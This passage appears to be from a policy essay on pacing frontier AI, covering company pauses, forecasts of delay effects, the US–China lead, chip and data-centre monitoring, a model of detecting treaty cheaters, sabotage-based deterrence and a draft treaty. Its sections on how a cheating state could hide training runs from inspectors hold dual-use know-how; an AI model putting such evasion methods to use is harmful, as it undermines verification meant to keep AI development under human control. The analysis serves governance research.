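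Another weakness of the 14-day rule is that Anthropic exempts safety and security work and decides which work qualifies. A researcher who uses a new model to find out why training goes wrong may be doing both safety and capability research.

Embedded evaluators could check both promises if they saw the schedules and the records of how staff used each model. Bank supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a great deal with this kind of access. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Each company also chooses which evaluators to admit, and can reverse that choice unless the law prevents it.

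OpenAI complained that it was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. To make comparison easier, it published its progress in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), calls it a good candidate for a shared measure. It would work only if an outsider tested every company's models on the same unseen text. OpenAI also measures perplexity before reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its finished models became far more capable.

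An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would link the companies' pauses. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop the relevant work and tell the others, who would stop similar work until adequate safeguards were in place. No such arrangement applied in September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd while OpenAI's most capable models were still paused.

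### Did the frontier slow down?

The published measurements show no slowdown. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, using data up to late October, after most of these pauses had taken place. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

But the data can't show whether progress would have been even faster without the pauses. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so losing 11 days of progress would lower the score by 0.4 points, and losing six weeks would lower it by 1.6. Even at Anthropic's faster rate on its own index, 29 points a year, six weeks amount to 3.3 points. A gap of that size would be hard to see because new models arrive irregularly and the scores are noisy. A delay to pretraining would also affect the scores only once the resulting model was finished.

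Forecasters have tried to calculate the effects instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
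| Wait 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By comparison, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the run starts with better methods.

A waiting period does more because it applies to every round of improvement, setting a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. In the earlier example with r = 2, if gains feed back only every three months, software efficiency reaches 18 times its starting level after two years, instead of becoming infinite, and about 1,700 times after three. The wait therefore removes the fastest part of the explosion and provides some extra months, but growth is still extremely fast.

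The table's figures also depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so under his proposal a company could make many small improvements, each below that threshold, and use all of them immediately. The acceleration that METR reported had also been very unlikely under the group's model, so I trust the ranking of the measures more than the number of weeks.

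### How long could one country slow down alone?

A law that bound every American developer would solve the problem between those companies but not between countries. The time available would then depend on the American lead over China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and adds two months to account for unreleased American models. The gap is so small partly because Chinese companies learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models (known as distillation), copy proven methods and buy last year's training data cheaply. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead, but distillation appears to erase about half of that lead.

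This makes an American slowdown less risky than it first seems. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. Giving up computing power would also shorten the lead less than one might expect. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it accounts for 13 months of the lead, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

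Both arguments work best before an intelligence explosion. Keeping a model private does not slow its owner's research, and ChinaTalk accepts that doing so isn't really pacing. Once AI does most of the research, computing power affects the rate of progress and not just the size of the lead. A country that halved its research chips would then keep losing ground for as long as the cut lasted. China might also do more original research if there were less to copy.

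A lead of seven to nine months is long enough for Amodei's waiting period, but Lifland thinks developers need many years to make superintelligence safe, which is why he considers a deal with China necessary.

### Chips and data centres

Countries that made an agreement would need a way to monitor each other, and chips are the most promising thing to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory those chips need. A small group of governments could therefore count most new AI chips as they left the factory and require buyers to report where the chips went.

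Large data centres are hard to hide too. They use as much electricity as a city and give off the same amount of heat, so satellites and power records can reveal them. Inspectors could compare the number of chips in each building with the number sold to its owner, and a large shortfall would suggest a hidden site.

Finding out what the chips are being used for is much harder. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, design a medicine or train a more capable AI. As Anthropic acknowledged in June, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Inspectors would need records of the work, or devices that measured it without revealing trade secrets, and a government might suspect that either was being used to spy.

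How much inspectors need to know depends on the rule. To enforce a limit on the total number of chips, they only need to count. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow the explosion while letting them keep serving customers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary use. If the rule stops a model until its developer has shown it to be safe, inspectors must also judge the evidence for safety, and experts don't yet agree on how to do that.

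Export controls use the same supply chain for a different purpose. Amodei supports three American bills to tighten them, including one that would require exported AI chips to report their location. Denying chips to China protects the American lead and slows Chinese research. It also encourages China to build its own supply chain, and foreigners would find it much harder to count chips from Chinese factories.

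### How quickly would inspectors have to find a cheater?

Suppose two equally advanced powers agree to pause, and one secretly continues while the other stands still. Take the accelerating path again, with r = 2, and let T be the time left before that path would reach infinity. After a time u, the cheater's software is ahead by a factor of

(T ÷ (T − u))^2

Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. If a tenfold lead is enough, the cheater has it once u reaches 68% of T. The other side therefore has about 16 months to act if the pause begins with two years left on the path, and about four months if it begins with six months left.

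The honest side has to stop the cheater as well as find the secret project. If it only resumed its own research after four months, it would stay four months behind, and on this path its disadvantage would keep growing. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month, and the honest side then needs two months to confirm the evidence and stop the cheater.

| Time left on the path when the pause starts | Time until the cheater is ten times ahead | Time available for detection | Chance of detection in time |
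|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16.4 months | 14.4 months | 78% |
| 1 year | 8.2 months | 6.2 months | 48% |
| 6 months | 4.1 months | 2.1 months | 20% |
| 3 months | 2.1 months | about a day | almost none |

Each side will keep to the pause if it expects cheating to leave it worse off. Suppose successful cheating is worth 1 to the cheater, a lasting joint pause 0.8, and an open race 0.4. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the agreement collapses and both sides get 0.4. If the chance of detection in time is p, the expected value of cheating is 0.4p + (1 − p), which is less than 0.8 only if p is above one-third. The pause holds in the first two rows and fails in the others. The two sides would have to start the pause at least eight and a half months before the end of the path.

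A faster explosion, like a late start, would make inspectors less likely to detect a cheater in time. If growth were five times as fast, the whole path would take less than five months, and the chance of detection in time would be about 13% even if the pause began at once. If growth were slowing down, with r = 0.5, the cheater would need more than four years to get ten times ahead, and inspectors would almost certainly find the project first.

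Beliefs about the prize also matter. If a successful cheater could expect only 0.9, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and the third row just about provides that. As in the race model, part of the danger comes from how bad each side thinks losing would be.

Controlling chips makes it much more likely that a secret project is detected in time. Suppose inspectors can account for most chips, so that a secret project has only a tenth of those it would otherwise use. If growth is proportional to chips, the project takes ten times as long. A cheater who starts with six months left on the path would then need about 41 months to get ten times ahead, and the chance of detection in time rises from 20% to 98%. Inspectors don't have to find every chip, as long as hidden projects stay small. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system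 needs, so it is greatest at the start of an agreement.

### Mutual sabotage

The honest side might stop a cheater by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking power stations or data centres. They think the major powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest agreeing on how a conflict would escalate and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

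This requires no trust, and it provides a way to stop the cheater in the example. Destroying half of the cheater's chips would double the time left on its path. But sabotage depends on detection as much as a treaty does, and the states involved would have no inspectors.

Deterring a bid for superintelligence is harder than deterring a nuclear attack. A government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would be obvious. To deter a superintelligence project, it would have to threaten to strike before the project succeeded, on the basis of incomplete evidence. A software explosion might take place inside existing data centres, with no visible signs outside. The threshold for a strike is also unclear. No government has said, for instance, whether a company whose AI led 50% or 90% of its research would be a legitimate target.

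States would respond to the threat of sabotage by hardening, spreading out and hiding their data centres, which would make detection even more difficult. The threat could support an agreement by making violations risky, but it seems a dangerous substitute for one.

### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would combine most of these measures. The United States and China would lead it. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 (2023), and require monitoring of somewhat smaller ones. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in registered facilities open to inspection. The parties could also act against countries that refused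 to join and tried to build superintelligence.

The two limits reinforce each other, because 16 of those chips, at typical efficiency, would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. Anyone with a cluster small enough to avoid registration would therefore be very slow, and would have to hide a larger one to move fast enough to matter.

Such low limits would stop frontier training. Cheating would be easier to recognise than under a rule that allowed large runs for some purposes, but every government and company would have to give up much more. A treaty that only slowed research, for instance by capping the chips used for it, might attract more support, but compliance would be harder to check.

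Timing is a serious obstacle for any version. Anthropic pointed out in June that the verification systems behind nuclear missile treaties took decades to build. If AI can do all AI research in 2027, as forecasters think it may, the parties would have to begin with what they could check almost immediately, such as chip sales, power use and the largest data centres, and add better methods later.

They would also have to decide who stops first. The Baruch Plan failed over that question in 1946. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. That is a strong argument against a long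 American pause without China, but with a lead of at least seven months, the United States would take a fairly small risk by pausing for a month or two for a chance at an agreement.
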